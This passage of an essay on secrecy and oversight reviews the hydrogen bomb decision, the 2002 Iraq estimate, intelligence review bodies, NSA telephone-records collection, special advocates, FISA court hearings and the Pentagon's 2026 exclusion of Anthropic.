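In this closed process, the advisers were remarkably frank with one another and with the commission, but too few people examined the alternatives. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, criticised the government in *Danger and Survival* (1988) for giving so little attention to a mutual pledge. The technical basis was also poor. Calculations by Stanislaw Ulam and others during 1950 showed that the favoured design would probably not work, and Ulam and Edward Teller found a workable approach only in 1951.

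It is harder to say that the decision to develop the hydrogen bomb was wrong. The physicist Herbert York argued in *The Advisors* (1976) that the United States could have waited and still caught up after a Soviet test. But Andrei Sakharov, who worked on the Soviet bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have treated American restraint as a trick or a weakness. Polls in early 1950 found that most Americans favoured building the bomb, so an open debate might have ended the same way.

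Oppenheimer returned to the subject as chairman of a State Department panel on disarmament, which worked from the spring of 1952 and reported in January 1953. The panel recommended candor about the arms race. It wanted the government to tell the public how fast the stockpiles were growing and how little any defence could do against them, but did not ask it to release weapon designs. Its members thought secrecy was also harming judgment inside the government, since many legislators and officials did not know these facts either. Oppenheimer had lost the argument of 1949 in private and had a motive to want a larger audience, but the panel's reasoning does not depend on his motive. President Eisenhower's staff began planning an "Operation Candor", which led to the "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953. In the speech, Eisenhower described the stockpile in general terms without saying how many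 weapons it held.

### The Iraq estimate

In September 2002, as the Bush administration sought authority for a war, Democratic senators asked the US intelligence agencies for a joint assessment of Iraq's weapons, called a National Intelligence Estimate. The agencies finished the classified version, about 90 pages long, in roughly three weeks and issued it on October 1. The CIA released a much shorter public version on October 4, and both houses of Congress had voted for the war resolution by October 11.

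The Senate Intelligence Committee compared the two versions in its July 2004 report on prewar intelligence and found that analysts and editors had removed or softened many of the doubts.

| Subject | Classified estimate | Public version |
|---|---|---|
| General wording | "We judge" or "we assess" before many conclusions | Many of the same conclusions as plain facts |
| Chemical stockpile | 100 to 500 tons, with an admission that analysts had "little specific information" | A few hundred tons, without the admission |
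| Nuclear program | State Department analysts saw no "compelling case" for a comprehensive effort | Dissent missing |
| Aluminum tubes | Energy Department experts, named as such, doubted that the tubes were for enriching uranium | "Some" specialists disagreed |
| Drones | Air Force intelligence doubted that their main purpose was to spread chemical or biological agents | Dissent missing |
| Biological weapons | List of ways Iraq could deliver them | Same list, with a possible attack on the US homeland added |

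Few of these omissions protected a source or a method. Disclosing that the Energy Department disagreed about the tubes would not have helped anyone build a weapon or find an informant. The omissions made the public case look stronger than the secret one, and the Senate committee concluded that they misrepresented the agencies' judgments to the public.

Legislators could have read the full text in a secure room. The Washington Post reported in April 2004 that no more than six senators and a handful of House members had gone beyond its five-page summary. The figure came from congressional aides responsible for the copies, not from a published log, so it may be inexact. Bob Graham, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee in 2002, read both versions, noticed the differences and voted against the war. He could describe his unease to colleagues but not quote the classified passages in public.

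The estimate would have been wrong even with its caveats restored. After the invasion, inspectors found that Iraq had no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons and had ended its nuclear program in 1991. The Senate committee blamed analysts' shared presumption that the weapons existed, which led them to treat ambiguous evidence as confirmation. Secrecy within the government made this worse. Much of the case that Iraq had mobile biological laboratories came from one Iraqi informant, code-named Curveball, whom German intelligence kept away from American interviewers. Some CIA officers doubted him, but readers of the estimate did not learn this.

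Outside inspectors did better on two points. The US government had held documents about an alleged Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger since October 2002, and it gave them to the International Atomic Energy Agency in February 2003. On March 7 the agency's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the UN Security Council that the documents were not authentic and that the tubes were probably not for enriching uranium. The agency had needed only weeks to find the forgery, but the invasion began less than two weeks after ElBaradei's report, so the correction came too late to change the decision.

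### Which features matter

Members of all three bodies disagreed in private, so the presence of dissenters does not separate good closed reasoning from bad. Whether the dissent and its reasons reach the people who decide seems to matter more. The hydrogen bomb advisers' objections went through a committee of three and then to a seven-minute meeting. Most legislators did not open the document that contained the objections about Iraq. In the invented case, an adviser who thinks the substation flaw is minor should therefore be able to put that view directly to whoever orders the delay. A public version of the reasons should also state that advisers disagreed, if this reveals no technical details.

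The Fed studies support keeping the private argument separate from the published reasons. Hansen and colleagues point to the Bank of England, where committee members argue freely on one day and read prepared explanations on the next. The bank publishes only the second day's transcript, after eight years. A committee on dangerous technology could similarly argue in private and then have each member write a signed explanation for later release. This would encourage preparation without exposing every tentative remark. In *Secret Government* (2021), the philosopher Brian Kogelmann also favours closed deliberation among legislators only if outsiders can hold them to account and the participants are chosen carefully.

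The Fed evidence probably doesn't extend to secret facts. Fed policymakers meet about eight times a year and have large staffs, and outside economists can criticise their decisions using mostly the same statistics. The evidence is therefore of some use for judging the effects of hiding who said what, but of very little use for judging the effects of hiding the facts. The hydrogen bomb and Iraq cases are closer to catastrophic-risk policy in this respect, as is closed expert review in biology. But the bomb and Iraq are only two cases, famous partly because people regret or dispute the outcome, and successful secret decisions may have had the same faults. They also concerned a weapon and a war, which are much harder to undo than a 90-day delay. The case for bringing in critics early is strongest when a decision can't be reversed, because a transcript published five years later comes too late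 to change it.

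## Who can examine the secrets on the public's behalf?

Critics can catch an error in a secret decision only if somebody lets them read the file. Most democracies therefore have some reviewers who are cleared to read secret files. In the invented case, such a reviewer could read the testers' findings about the substation flaw and tell the public whether the findings justify a 90-day delay. The value of that verdict would depend on who picked the reviewer, what the agency had to hand over, and whether the reviewer had staff who could repeat the test.

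### The main kinds of reviewer

Until the 1970s the US Congress mostly trusted the intelligence agencies to regulate themselves, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence* (2018). After revelations of domestic spying and assassination plots, the Senate set up a permanent intelligence committee in 1976, and the House followed in 1977. Britain's equivalent, the Intelligence and Security Committee, dates from 1994 and has nine members from both houses of Parliament.

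Britain and Australia also give part of the job to a single senior lawyer, who reads secret material and reports on how terrorism law works in practice. Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA), created in 2019, has its own staff and can follow an operation through every federal department. The Dutch review board, known as the TIB, checks ministers' permissions for hacking, tapping and similar methods before the intelligence services may use them. US agencies have inspectors general, who work inside the agencies they investigate and have their own staff. The US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) reviews counterterrorism programmes for their effect on privacy. It has four part-time members and a full-time chairman, according to beSpacific's *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Issues Report*.

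| Reviewer | Who appoints and removes | What it may demand | Technical staff | Power to publish | Power to block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US intelligence committees | Party leaders in each chamber | Nearly everything in law, less in practice | Few | Yes, but the full chamber decides if the president objects | Only through laws and budgets |
| UK Intelligence and Security Committee | Parliament, from the prime minister's nominees | Agency information, unless a minister refuses | Few | Yes, after the prime minister removes sensitive passages | No |
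| UK reviewer of terrorism law | Home Secretary | Access by custom, without a general power to compel | Almost none | Home Secretary must lay reports before Parliament | No |
| Australian monitor | Governor-General, on the government's advice; removal only for cause | Documents and testimony, on pain of prosecution | Small office | Government must table an unclassified version | No |
| Canada's NSIRA | Cabinet, after consulting party leaders; removal only for cause | Everything except Cabinet confidences | Yes | Redacted reports | No |
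| Dutch TIB | Government, from candidates the lower house puts forward | What it needs to judge each request | One technical member | Annual reports | Yes |
| US inspectors general | President and Senate for the main agencies; president can remove | Agency records, though some agency heads can halt an inquiry | Yes | Unclassified versions | No |
| PCLOB | President and Senate; courts are deciding whether the president can remove members freely | Executive-branch records | Few | Unclassified reports | No |

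Only the Dutch board can stop an operation, because a minister's permission lapses if the board finds it unlawful. But the board judges one request at a time, so it has little opportunity to consider whether a whole programme is worth having. Bert Hubert, its technical member, resigned in 2022 over a bill that reduced the board's say on the technical risks of hacking. Since 2024, ministers have been able to appeal some of its decisions to the highest administrative court. The other bodies can only report and recommend. The same is true of the US biosecurity board, a panel of scientists who advise on dangerous research.

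Formal powers to demand and publish information are often weaker in practice. In 2018 the British committee cut short an inquiry into the mistreatment of detainees because the prime minister would not let it question most of the officers it wanted to hear from. In October 2019 it sent a report on Russian interference to the next prime minister, Boris Johnson. He did not clear the report for publication before the December election, and the public first saw it in July 2020.

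Governments can also remove reviewers. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general at once, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. In September a federal judge ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate anyone.

### One review from start to finish

In March 2009 the Senate Intelligence Committee voted 14 to 1 to investigate how the CIA had detained and interrogated terrorism suspects after the September 11 attacks. It asked for cables, emails and internal memos, but the CIA would not send them to the committee's secure offices. Senate staff instead read them on a separate computer network in a building the agency had leased in northern Virginia. Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the committee, described the arrangement to the Senate in March 2014. CIA contractors checked every document before releasing it, and more than six million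 pages arrived without an index. In 2010 the agency removed about 920 documents or pages it had already made available.

The staff worked almost entirely from documents, because a criminal investigation into the same events made CIA officers unwilling to give interviews. In December 2012 the committee voted 9 to 6 to approve a report of more than 6,000 pages. The CIA sent back a long rebuttal the following June. Early in 2014 the committee learned that CIA employees had searched the computers its staff were using. The agency's inspector general confirmed this, and its director apologised.

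In April 2014 the committee voted to ask for the release of a summary of about 500 pages. The White House put the CIA in charge of the redactions. The first redacted version came back in August, and the committee rejected it because it thought the cuts hid the evidence for its findings. The two sides argued for four months, particularly over whether the summary could use pseudonyms for CIA officers. The summary came out on December 9, 2014, and the full report stayed secret.

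Kibbe (2014), in *The Senate's torture report shows how hamstrung Congressional oversight*, notes that the Senate report is full of examples of the CIA giving its overseers inaccurate accounts. The staff could expose these only because they could compare the agency's briefings with its internal records. Getting the records took years, and the interrogations had ended before the inquiry began. A reviewer working at that pace could not say anything useful about a 90-day delay until long after it was over.

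### The telephone-records programme

The US National Security Agency's collection of Americans' telephone records is a better test of oversight because all three branches of government reviewed the programme while it was running.

President George W. Bush started the bulk collection of Americans' call records on his own authority in October 2001. In May 2006 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which considers surveillance requests in closed session, approved it under Section 215 of the Patriot Act. This section let the FBI obtain business records relevant to an authorized terrorism investigation. Government lawyers argued that virtually every American's call records were relevant, because analysts needed the whole collection to find the few that mattered. The court accepted this argument without hearing an opposing lawyer, and its judges did not fully explain their reasoning in writing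 until 2013.

Telephone companies sent the agency the numbers, times and lengths of calls every day, but not what people said. The agency kept these records for five years. To search them, an analyst needed a "seed" number reasonably suspected of a link to terrorism, and could then retrieve the records of its contacts (the first step), their contacts (the second) and those numbers' contacts (the third). PCLOB's *Report on the Telephone Records Program* (2014) calculates that if each number has 75 new contacts, the first step reaches 75 numbers, the second 5,625 (75 × 75) and the third 421,875. Analysts used about 300 seeds in 2012, so the searches could reach a very large number of people with no connection to terrorism.

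The court relied on what the agency told it. In January 2009 Justice Department lawyers discovered that the agency had been checking incoming records daily against a list of 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935 met the standard of suspicion. The agency had told the court for years that all of them did. Judge Reggie Walton restricted the searches for several months, but the public did not learn of it until 2013.

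Many legislators knew about the programme too. The intelligence committees received detailed briefings. Before Congress renewed Section 215 in 2010 and 2011, the Justice Department prepared classified papers for other members to read in a secure room. The House intelligence committee did not share the 2011 paper with the rest of the House, although members could attend briefings. Members who learned the facts could not discuss them with voters.

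Ron Wyden, a Democrat on the Senate committee, tried to alert the public without revealing the secret. In May 2011 he told the Senate that Americans would be stunned and angry when they learned how their government had secretly interpreted the Patriot Act. Few people could guess what he meant. At a public hearing in March 2013 he asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the agency collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered "No, sir" and then "not wittingly". Wyden's office had sent him the question the day before, and afterwards offered him a chance to correct his answer. Clapper conceded that his answer was "clearly erroneous" only after the programme became public, and said he had been thinking of a different one.

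It became public in June 2013, when *The Guardian* published a court order that Edward Snowden, a contractor for the agency, had leaked. PCLOB then reviewed the programme. Congress had made the board independent in 2007, but the Senate did not confirm any members until 2012 or a chairman until May 2013.

In January 2014 the board found, by three votes to two, that Section 215 did not authorize the programme. The majority reasoned that the records had no connection to any specific investigation when the National Security Agency collected them, and that the government's reading of "relevant" had practically no limit. The law also let the FBI, rather than the NSA, obtain records. The board recommended ending the programme.

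Its finding on results weakened the official case even more. According to Free Government Information, the board examined a handful of investigations in detail and found none in which the programme had directly helped to uncover an unknown plot. The programme had arguably helped to identify one unknown suspect, but he was not planning an attack and the FBI might have found him anyway. The dissenters, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, objected to measuring the programme by plots stopped. They argued that call records also help investigators rule out leads, and that the collection might prove useful in a future attack. Their objection is fair, but it gives no reason to think the benefit was large.

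In May 2015 a federal appeals court also held that the law did not permit the programme. In June, Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended bulk collection, left the records with the telephone companies and required the surveillance court to publish or summarize its important opinions. The board later studied the narrower system that replaced bulk collection. In 2020, after the agency had shut it down, the board reported that the system had cost about $100 million and led to one significant investigation.

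### Why three approvals did not amount to consent

When the programme became public, officials could say truthfully that the president, the courts and Congress had all approved it. They also argued that Congress had accepted their interpretation of the law by renewing it, since courts often presume this when Congress renews a law without changing it. PCLOB rejected the argument, writing that applying the presumption here would undermine the public's ability to know the law and hold representatives accountable for their choices (quoted in Techdirt, 2014). Americans could look up how their senators had voted on Section 215, but they could not learn from its text that a yes vote kept a record of their calls in a government database.

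Chinen makes the general point that people have not really agreed to anything if the other side has withheld the relevant information. Defenders of the programme could reply that voters delegate decisions so that they don't need to know every detail. Delegation can justify keeping the choice of seed numbers secret, since publishing those would have warned the suspects. It is much harder to justify hiding the meaning of a law that applied to nearly everyone with a telephone, so the programme was a case of secret law.

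The three approvals were also less independent than they looked, because the judges and the legislators both learned what the programme did from the agency that ran it. Neither had a routine way to find out whether the programme was stopping attacks, and the court's task was to decide whether it was lawful. If the agency's account was wrong, the error affected all three approvals, so counting them separately gave people more confidence than they should have had.

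Clapper later came close to accepting the case for openness. Good Authority's *Effective oversight of the CIA depends on Congress* (2014) quotes him as saying that if officials had explained the programme and its safeguards soon after September 11, "We wouldn't have had the problem we had." His judgment is worth more than a critic's because he knew what harm publication might have done. Congress then debated the method openly and kept a limited version of it, which also fits his judgment.

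The leak also shows a gap in the reviewers' powers. Wyden knew enough to object but could only hint. The board was independent enough to say that the programme had achieved little, but it did so after a contractor had broken the law. If reviewers could disclose that they disagreed with a secret legal interpretation, without describing the operation behind it, the public would not have to rely so heavily on leaks.

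### What happened to the privacy board

On January 21, 2025, the White House personnel office emailed two of PCLOB's Democratic members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, asking them to resign within two days, and dismissed them when they refused, according to JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025). The third Democrat, chair Sharon Bradford Franklin, also lost her seat. That left Beth Williams, a Republican, as the only member of a board that needs three for a quorum.

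LeBlanc and Felten, a computer scientist, sued. In May 2025 their case came before Judge Walton, who had dealt with the National Security Agency's misstatements in 2009. He ruled that the removals were illegal, because an unlimited power to dismiss members would leave the board "beholden to the very authority it is supposed to oversee" (The Record, *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*). He ordered both members reinstated. The federal appeals court in Washington suspended his order on July 1, in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025). According to Bloomberg Law, the court reasoned that any limit Congress places on the president's removal power must be explicit, and that the law creating the board contains none.

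The appeal then waited for *Trump v. Slaughter*, a Supreme Court case about the Federal Trade Commission. On June 29, 2026, the Court held 6–3 that the president may dismiss the agency's commissioners at will. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the ruling rests on the commission's executive power. Because the commission writes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies, its members must answer to the president. The Court declined to define the limits of executive power. Chief Justice Roberts acknowledged that some offices may not exercise it, but his examples were courts and the Federal Reserve, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026).

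PCLOB has none of the commission's powers, since it only investigates and reports. That helps the dismissed members on the constitutional question, but they still have to show that Congress protected them from removal. When the appeals court heard argument on November 17, 2026, their lawyer pointed out that Congress had moved the board out of the president's executive office and deleted from its founding law the clause saying that members served at the president's pleasure (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump*). The court had not announced a ruling by early December.

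*Slaughter* may force American legislators to choose between giving a review board the power to block an agency's action and protecting its members from dismissal. A board with that power starts to look like part of the executive, and the president can probably dismiss its members. A board that can only publish reports is more likely to keep its members protected, provided that Congress writes the protection into law. The Congressional Research Service suggests quorum rules as another safeguard, because an agency that needs several members to act cannot act with only one. PCLOB had such a rule, but in October 2024 its members adopted a policy that let staff publish some reports without a quorum.

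The staff used this policy on April 2, 2026, to issue the board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026). Section 702 allows US agencies to collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants, including messages Americans send them. Congress was about to decide whether to renew Section 702. The full board had approved the project in December 2024 but never voted on the finished report. Congress, the White House and the agencies received a longer classified version.

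The staff concluded that the programme was highly valuable and that the FBI was following the rules much better than before. FBI searches for information about Americans fell by 87 percent, from 57,094 in 2023 to 7,413 in 2025, and 98.5 percent of those in the first months after a 2024 reform complied with the procedures. The staff also worried that agents might now be searching too little. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) gives the 2024 count as 5,518, so searches fell sharply that year and then rose by about a third in 2025.

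Reactions depended partly on people's views of the programme. The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026) called the report a strong case for renewal. Wyden told people not to fall for it, and Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology called it a "BethCLOB report". The Cato Institute (2026) said it was not a PCLOB report "in any meaningful sense". A board spokesperson replied that the staff had followed rules the full board had adopted.

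The finding on compliance is probably sound, because the surveillance court and the Justice Department's inspector general reached similar conclusions in 2025. The judgment of the programme's value is weaker. The staff say that 63 percent of articles in the president's daily intelligence briefing in 2025 used Section 702 information, but this measures how often analysts use the material, not what would happen without it. In 2023, as Tucker reported, the board's three-member Democratic majority recommended that agencies get court approval before reading Americans' communications. The other members disagreed, and readers could compare the two sides, whereas in 2026 nobody on the board could publish a dissent.

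PCLOB still exists, and in 2026 it continued to discuss with European officials its part in safeguards for data transfers, according to its *Events and Press* page. A victory for the dismissed members would still leave it without a quorum. Under the district court's 2025 order, Felten's term could not have lasted beyond January 29, 2026, so LeBlanc's return would bring the board to two of the three members needed for a quorum.

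### Does oversight make a state stronger?

The political scientist Michael Colaresi argues that oversight can be an advantage to a democracy, although officials often treat it as a loss of security. Under what he calls retrospective oversight, citizens who expect to learn the truth later have more reason to support a secret policy now, and officials who expect investigation have less reason to abuse their secrecy.

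In *A Boom with Review*, Colaresi (2012) tested the idea on international disputes. He built a dataset of the laws and institutions that can reveal old secrets in democracies, including freedom-of-information laws that cover national security, legislative powers of investigation and press freedom. He then used a Bradley-Terry model, a method for estimating competitors' strengths from who beats whom. In its simplest form, a side's chance of winning is its own strength divided by the sum of both sides' strengths. With invented numbers, a country of strength 3 facing one of strength 2 wins 60 percent of the time (3/5). If oversight raised its strength to 4, it would win 67 percent of the time (4/6).

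Colaresi found that democracies with these institutions were more likely to win disputes than democracies without them, and inflicted more casualties on their enemies. In an article for Good Authority, he wrote that US institutions for investigating past security policy were the strongest in the democratic world in 1975 but had slipped towards the middle by 2005.

This is useful evidence against the claim that oversight always weakens a country, but it can't show that adding a reviewer would cause better results. Democracies with strong oversight may have more capable civil services or armies, and a statistical model can only adjust for the differences it measures. The data also combine reviewers with newspapers and public-records laws. Helga Hernes, who once headed Norway's oversight committee, points out in a review of Colaresi's book that such committees rarely examine foreign policy and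 mostly watch for surveillance of citizens. If so, they are very unlikely to be the main reason countries win disputes. In 2018, *Democracy, transparency, and secrecy in crisis* noted that nobody had yet tested whether states with more retrospective oversight act more secretly, as Colaresi's explanation requires.

Reviewers also need enough people and knowledge to do the work. For *The Roots of Weak Congressional Intelligence Oversight*, Zegart interviewed more than eighty intelligence officials, legislators and staff, nearly all of whom thought US oversight was bad and getting worse. Only 2 of the 535 members of Congress at the time had ever worked in an intelligence agency. Bob Graham, a former chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that learning the basics usually took half of a member's eight-year term on the committee. In 2005 the House Intelligence Committee held 23 hearings,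 while the committee on foreign affairs held 104. The low number of hearings may partly reflect work done informally, as Zegart acknowledges, but the shortage of expertise is harder to dismiss.

She blames legislators' incentives, because voters pay little attention to intelligence and legislators can't tell them much about their committee work. Congress also has less leverage over the agencies than it might, because it splits control of the intelligence budget between committees. War on the Rocks reports that a given issue often has fewer than ten staff overseeing it, and that the committees must bargain for information with the agencies they oversee. In Britain, the Intelligence and Security Committee complained in 2025 that its small staff still belonged to the Cabinet Office, which is part of the government it examines.

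Adding reviewers will not necessarily help. Tobias Gibson, replying to Colaresi in the Good Authority article that quotes Clapper, warns that each overseer may leave the hard work to the others. He also thinks Colaresi overlooks inspectors general, who already work inside the agencies. This gives them good access to records but also means they can be fired. For the substation flaw, one office with engineers who could rerun the government's test would probably be more useful than several committees hearing the same briefing.

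Capture is harder to measure. Reviewers who spend years with an agency may come to see its problems as the agency does, or stay friendly to keep their access. Zegart argues that term limits, a common remedy, mostly drive out the few legislators who have learned the subject. The Senate committee's record under Feinstein is mixed evidence of capture. It fought the CIA for years over the interrogation report, yet in October 2013 it voted 11 to 4 for a bill that would have kept the telephone-records programme going. Its members may have been too close to the NSA but not the CIA, or may have believed that the records were useful. Outsiders could start to tell which explanation was right only when PCLOB published its evidence on the programme's results three months later.

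## Can someone argue against evidence they are not allowed to see?

Reviewers who want to stay on good terms with an agency may not look hard for weaknesses in its case. Courts normally deal with this by hearing an opponent, who has a strong reason to find them. In a secret case, the natural opponent is the person or company the decision affects, but the government won't let them read the evidence.

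### What a one-sided hearing leaves out

A judge who hears only officials can be honest and careful and still get the answer wrong, because officials choose what goes into the file. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge starts out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that a man is a foreign agent. Investigators have ten reports about him from independent sources, each of whom is right 70 percent of the time. Five reports indicate that he is an agent and five that he is not, so a judge who read all ten would still put the chance at 50 percent. If the investigators submit only the five that support them, a judge who doesn't know about the others would put it at 98.6 percent. This can happen without any lying, since the investigators may sincerely believe that the other five sources were mistaken.

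The judge can ask whether any contrary evidence exists, but the officials who answer are the same ones making the case. If the suspect knew of the evidence, he could explain that a suspicious payment was a loan from a cousin, and bring the cousin to court. Judges also hear only one side before issuing ordinary search warrants, but suspects usually learn of the search and can challenge it at trial, while in secret cases they may never get that chance.

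### The British special advocate

Britain changed how it handles secret evidence in deportation cases after losing a case at the European Court of Human Rights. The government had detained Karamjit Singh Chahal, a Sikh activist, since 1990 and wanted to deport him to India because it considered him a danger to national security. Three advisers reviewed the evidence in private. Chahal could speak to them, but he could not bring a lawyer or see more than an outline of the case, and the Home Secretary could ignore their advice. In *Chahal v United Kingdom* (1996), the court held that this was not a proper judicial check on his detention, and pointed to Canada's use of security-cleared lawyers as a fairer method. In 1997, Parliament created a special immigration court and introduced special advocates, who are cleared lawyers that argue an excluded party's case in a closed hearing.

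1. The government divides its evidence into an open part and a closed part. The Attorney General appoints a special advocate from a list of cleared barristers, usually the one the client prefers.
2. Before reading the closed file, the advocate can talk freely with the client and the client's ordinary lawyers.
3. Once the advocate has the file, they may not discuss the case with the client unless the court permits it. The client can still send written messages, but the advocate can only acknowledge them.
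4. The advocate argues that the government should move some closed evidence into the open part, or provide a gist, an unclassified summary of its substance. If the judge agrees, the government can refuse, but it then normally has to stop relying on that evidence.
5. The client and the ordinary lawyers leave the courtroom. The advocate cross-examines the government's witnesses and argues the client's case.

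The ban on contact with the client does the most damage. An advocate who reads that the client met a bomb-maker on a certain day cannot ask where the client was without permission. The government sees any request for permission, so advocates rarely make one, for fear of revealing their thinking. They mostly have to look for contradictions within the file, which sometimes works. In 2006 a special advocate who happened to be acting in two cases noticed that the Home Office had given inconsistent secret evidence about the same false passport. An advocate in only one of the cases could easily have missed it.

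The gist rule is a partial remedy. In *A v United Kingdom* (2009), the European Court considered the cases of foreigners whom Britain had detained without trial as suspected terrorists. It held that a special advocate is an adequate safeguard only if the detainee knows enough about the allegations to give the advocate useful instructions. Four of the detainees did not know enough. Two of them knew that the government accused them of raising money and had seen evidence that money had moved, but the evidence connecting it to terrorism was secret.

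Later that year, in *AF (No 3)*, nine judges of the House of Lords applied the rule to control orders, which restricted where suspects could live and whom they could meet. A suspect must get the gist of the case even if this harms security, and general assertions are not enough when the decision rests mainly on secret evidence. Lord Hoffmann agreed only because the European ruling bound him. He thought the ruling was wrong and might destroy the control-order system. The government dropped some orders, including AF's, to avoid disclosing more, but the system survived until 2011, when Parliament replaced it with a similar one. Hoffmann still had reason to worry, because even a summary can expose an informant if it describes a meeting of only three people.

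The rule does not cover every case. In 2011 the Supreme Court held that an immigration officer who had lost his security clearance had no absolute right to a gist of the secret evidence, since his liberty was not at stake. In another case that year, it refused to let judges hold closed hearings in ordinary damages claims without Parliament's permission. Lord Kerr warned in that case that "evidence which has been insulated from challenge may positively mislead." Parliament gave permission in the Justice and Security Act 2013, which requires judges to consider ordering a gist but does not guarantee one.

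The special advocates opposed the change. In response to the government's proposal, 57 of the 69 then on the list signed a statement calling closed hearings inherently unfair. They complained that they could not in practice call their own expert witnesses, that the government disclosed material late, and that they had trouble finding earlier closed judgments. Their complaints deserve particular weight because they are among the few critics who have read the secret files. An official review of the Act was due after five years, but Duncan Ouseley, a retired judge, did not publish it until November 2022. He found the procedure workable and the advocates often effective, but accepted that they needed better support.

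### The American surveillance court

The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approved the telephone-records programme, gives the target no advocate. An FBI agent swears to the facts, Justice Department lawyers submit the application, and one of 11 judges decides whether there is probable cause to think the target is a foreign power's agent. The court's legal staff question the government, often before it files a final version. In 2018 the court received 1,318 applications, modified 261 and denied 72 wholly or in part. But it can assess only what officials have told it. If the government later prosecutes the target, courts almost never let the defence read the application.

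Since 2015 the court has had to keep a list of outside experts called amici curiae (friends of the court). A judge must appoint one when a case raises a new or significant legal question, unless the judge finds this inappropriate. Judges have made fewer than ten appointments a year. Amici do not represent the target and cannot contact them, but in 2018 they helped persuade a judge that the FBI's rules for searching surveillance data about Americans were inadequate, partly because agents did not record their reasons for each search. A higher court largely agreed, and the FBI had to change its rules.

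The Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act of 2024 made amici more common by requiring the court to appoint one for its yearly review of Section 702, the foreign surveillance programme, unless this would be inappropriate or cause undue delay. But it also limited amici to issues that the court identifies, which is a serious restriction because an opponent is most useful for raising points the judge has missed. A less noticed provision may matter more because it has a lawyer test the facts, which amici rarely did. For applications aimed at Americans, the court must now have a lawyer write an analysis of the evidence and its weaknesses, and recommend whether to approve the application.

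### The Carter Page applications

The best evidence of what one-sided hearings miss comes from the FBI's surveillance of Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. Four judges approved four successive orders between October 2016 and June 2017. In December 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general reported 17 significant errors or omissions in the applications, including seven in the first application. He found no documentary or testimonial evidence that political bias influenced the decision to open the underlying investigation. The department later conceded that the last two orders were invalid.

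The applications relied heavily on reports by Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer working for a firm that Trump's opponents had hired. The more someone arguing against the applications could read, the better their chance of catching the faults would have been.

| Fault | With the application alone | With the FBI's file |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated how far earlier cases had confirmed Steele's reporting | Could demand proof | Likely to catch it |
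| Left out Page's denials to an FBI informant | Unlikely to catch it | Likely to catch it |
| Left out that Steele's main source had contradicted him | Could demand the interview notes, since later applications mentioned the interview | Likely to catch it |
| Left out that Page had been an approved contact of the CIA | Unlikely to catch it | Likely to catch it, because the CIA had told the FBI in 2016 |
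| An FBI lawyer altered an email to say that Page was "not a source" | Could not catch it | Could catch it only by asking the CIA |

Page could have mentioned his dealings with the CIA at once, but surveillance reveals little once its target has been warned. A special advocate who read only the application could have asked good questions but answered few of them. Under the 2015 law, the court would probably not have appointed an amicus, because the problems were factual and the case raised no new legal question. The inspector general's office also had time and access that no courtroom opponent would have. It read more than a million documents over more than a year and a half.

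He then checked whether the Page case was unusual. FBI rules require a file of documents supporting every factual statement in an application. In March 2020 his office reported on 29 applications from eight field offices. The FBI could not find the file for four of them, and the other 25 all contained apparent errors or unsupported facts, about 20 each on average. The FBI and the Justice Department eventually told the court of 209 errors in the 29 applications but considered only four material. A broader audit in 2021 found missing or incomplete files for 183 of more than 7,000 applications.

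These figures suggest that careless checking was common and that errors as grave as those in the Page case were probably less common. But the audit is weak evidence about how common grave errors were, because it compared what agents had written with their supporting documents. That method could not reveal facts the agents had left out, and omissions caused much of the harm in the Page case.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

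A company may know more about its technology than the officials who restrict it. The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, shows what can go wrong when officials don't consult the company. This dispute is separate from the June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models.

In late 2025 the Defense Department, now also called the Department of War, asked to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow its use for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the company was a supply-chain risk, meaning a supplier that might sabotage or manipulate government systems.

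Anthropic received a formal letter on March 4. The letter repeated the conclusions the law requires, such as that no milder measure was available, and gave the company 30 days to appeal. The reasons were in a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with the company. Anthropic saw the memo only after it sued on March 9. The department had used two statutes. In a brief in its second lawsuit, Anthropic (2026) reported that on March 19 it received the determination at issue in that case.

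Michael mainly argued that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. The company answered with sworn statements that it cannot reach a model once the department has installed it, that an installed model does not change, and that the department tests every replacement. The government offered no evidence against this and argued instead that Anthropic might hide something in a future model.

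In August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California threw out the designation under one statute in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). Judge Rita Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for publicly criticizing it, and that the statute covers covert sabotage by an adversary, not open insistence on contract terms. She also found a "core misunderstanding" of the technology that Anthropic could easily have corrected. The government must disclose the unclassified material it relies on and allow a written reply before labelling an organization a security risk, unless it shows a specific need for urgency. This requirement is weaker than the British gist rule because it does not cover the classified material.

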